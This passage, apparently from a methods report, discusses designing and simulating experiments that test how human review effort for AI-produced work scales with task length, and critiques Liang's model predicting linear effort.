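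The researcher also has to assume which curve is true. Harman and Müller (2017) call this "counter to the very aim of the experiment" in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, and propose a criterion that treats the two models alike. For review time, the assumed parameter values affect the number of reviews much more than the lengths. If the set-up time were 5 minutes instead of 20, the best middle length would be 4.7 hours, but the study would need 462 reviews. If it were 60 minutes, the best middle length would be 7.4 hours and 54 reviews would be enough. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) develops designs for a range of parameter values instead of one guess.

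With more than two candidate curves, researchers need a rule for combining the gaps between them. *Optimizing experimental designs for model selection of ion channel drug-binding mechanisms* compared 15 models of how drugs bind to a channel in the cell membrane, and looked for the experiment with the largest median gap between pairs of models. Researchers could also choose task lengths in stages, refitting the curves after a first batch of reviews and picking lengths for the next batch where the curves still differ. *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation* (Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, 2011) took a similar approach in memory experiments, using the results so far to choose the next delay between learning and testing that would help tell a power curve of forgetting from an exponential one.

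Calculating the design seems worth the trouble. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a 2018 study in which experts in economics and behavioural science chose the settings for an economic game. Their design was more expensive and less informative than one found by computer.

### Scoring the curves on held-out lengths

An analyst can compare the curves by fitting each to some of the lengths and predicting the review times at a length left out of the fit. Suppose typical review times are 30, 60 and 180 minutes for tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours. Fitted to these, the power law predicts 412 minutes for a 64-hour task, and the fixed-cost curve predicts 660, the true value. Because review times vary by proportions, the analyst would score each prediction by the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual times.

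Holding out whole lengths is important for testing extrapolation. If she instead held out a random tenth of the reviews, every length would still appear in the data used for fitting, so the score would mostly measure how well each curve fits between 1 and 64 hours.

Held-out lengths can also count against a correct curve when the data are noisy. The fixed-cost curve is the interaction curve with c = 0, so the interaction curve never fits the training data worse if the analyst fits both by the same rule. But its extrapolations are sensitive to errors in those data. With 31 reviews, the standard error of the typical time at 16 hours is about 11%. If that time came out 10% too high, at 198 minutes, an interaction curve through the three points would predict 1,038 minutes at 64 hours, proportionally about as far above the truth as the power law's prediction is below it. Using more training lengths,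 or repeating the exercise with each length held out in turn, would reduce the problem.

### Simulating the study before running it

Researchers can test a design and its analysis by simulation before paying any reviewers. They choose a true curve, draw random reviewer speeds and task difficulties, add noise to each review, and run the planned analysis on the simulated times. After 1,000 repetitions, they can see whether the estimated exponent is right on average, how often its 95% interval contains the true value, and how often the test detects a bend. If the true curve is a power law, the test should detect a bend in about 5% of runs. With 1,000 runs, an estimated rate of 80% is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. Jørgensen and Kitchenham ran this kind of check when they simulated errors in project size.

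Lijo simulated a study to test which intervals are trustworthy when each person does many tasks. In it, 16 workers did 15 tasks each, and the effect differed between workers. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the truth 88% of the time when it resampled tasks and 91% when it resampled workers. Intervals computed by leaving out one worker at a time, with a correction for small samples, contained the truth 95% of the time.

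A simulation can also show whether a study could tell two curves apart. In *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) use a technique called landscaping, in which they generate data from model A and fit model B to it, then do the reverse. If the power law fits data from the fixed-cost curve as well as the fixed-cost curve does, a good fit to real reviews doesn't show which curve is right. Researchers could also simulate reviewers who stop early or become less thorough, and check whether they would mistake this for an effect of length.

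A simulation's result always depends on what the researchers put into it. Lijo says his own simulations check algebra and estimators but "do not verify the world."

### Liang's prediction of linear effort

That limit applies to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, in which Liang gives the most explicit published argument for an exponent of 1. The paper treats a task as a sequence of E decisions and makes five assumptions:

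- The decisions are roughly independent, and each takes a constant amount of human effort.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share ν is novel.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the size of the output.
- The person knows what she wants before the work starts.
- The AI system does not learn during the task.

Human effort H is then the sum of four terms, for specifying the work, verifying it, correcting it and dividing it up:

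H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E.

Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping", since the sum of four terms proportional to E is also proportional to E. The less obvious prediction is that effort has no sublinear range between linear and constant. It grows linearly if any of the four coefficients is above zero and stays constant only if all four are zero. A better AI system lowers the total coefficient but leaves the exponent at 1. In the simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a more capable system that corrected most of its own errors reduced human effort from 0.841 to 0.360 units per decision.

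The exponents between 0.999 and 1.004 came from simulations. For each decision, the program drew at random whether it was novel and whether the AI system got it right. The person spent 1 unit specifying each novel decision, 2 units correcting each error the system had not caught, and in most configurations 0.05 units verifying each decision, novel or not. Liang ran the simulation 50 times at each of nine sizes from 10 to 5,000 decisions, averaged the runs and fitted a log-log regression.

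With 10% of decisions novel, these costs average 0.38 units per decision at every size, so the fitted exponent had to be 1, apart from chance. The part that corresponds to review time is exactly 0.05·E, with no randomness. The model has no set-up cost or early stopping, and its decisions are independent, so it has no cross-checking. Adding a set-up cost equal to the effort of 100 decisions would have lowered the fitted exponent to about 0.63. The fits recover the linearity that the model assumes and give no evidence about reviewers. Liang writes that the simulations instantiate the model and do not prove it.

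The absence of a sublinear range also holds only for very large tasks. In another of the paper's calculations, effort on routine decisions grows with the logarithm of E, and the total is νE + 2(1 − ν)·log₂E + 0.05E. With 1% of decisions novel, the local exponent of this formula is 0.46 at 100 decisions and 0.87 at 2,000, the largest size in that calculation. An organisation whose tasks fell in this range would see clearly sublinear effort.

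Liang also cites outside findings as consistent with the model, including METR's first trial, as well as surveys and activity logs in which AI use did not speed up software delivery. These findings concern whether AI saves time overall. None compares human effort on short and long tasks, so they are equally consistent with other exponents.

The paper lists conditions under which its prediction would fail, and says that of its predictions, the absence of a sublinear range is "the one most likely to be wrong." If one high-level instruction settles many later decisions, the exponent could fall slightly below 1. If the AI system learned during the task, so that the share of novel decisions shrank in proportion to the work already done, the effort of specifying the task would grow only with the logarithm of E. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the framework to fail, but knew of no system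 that learned this way. Tests and proofs could keep verification effort constant. Total effort could be constant where a person can state the whole goal in advance and a machine can check the result.

Those exceptions all lower the exponent, but it could also be higher than the assumption of independent decisions implies. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a person checking AI research has to reconstruct the system's chain of reasoning, so the effort grows with the depth of inference as well as the amount of work. If review time were proportional to length times depth, and depth doubled whenever length quadrupled, the exponent would be 1.5.

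An experiment on review time could test the linear prediction against each alternative, but each test needs different task lengths. Cross-checking shows up in long tasks and set-up time in short ones. Between one and four hours, the slope of the fixed-cost curve is 0.5, and 12 reviews at each length would be enough to distinguish it from the linear slope of 1. Between 16 and 64 hours, the slope is 0.94, and distinguishing it from 1 would take about 750 reviews at each length.
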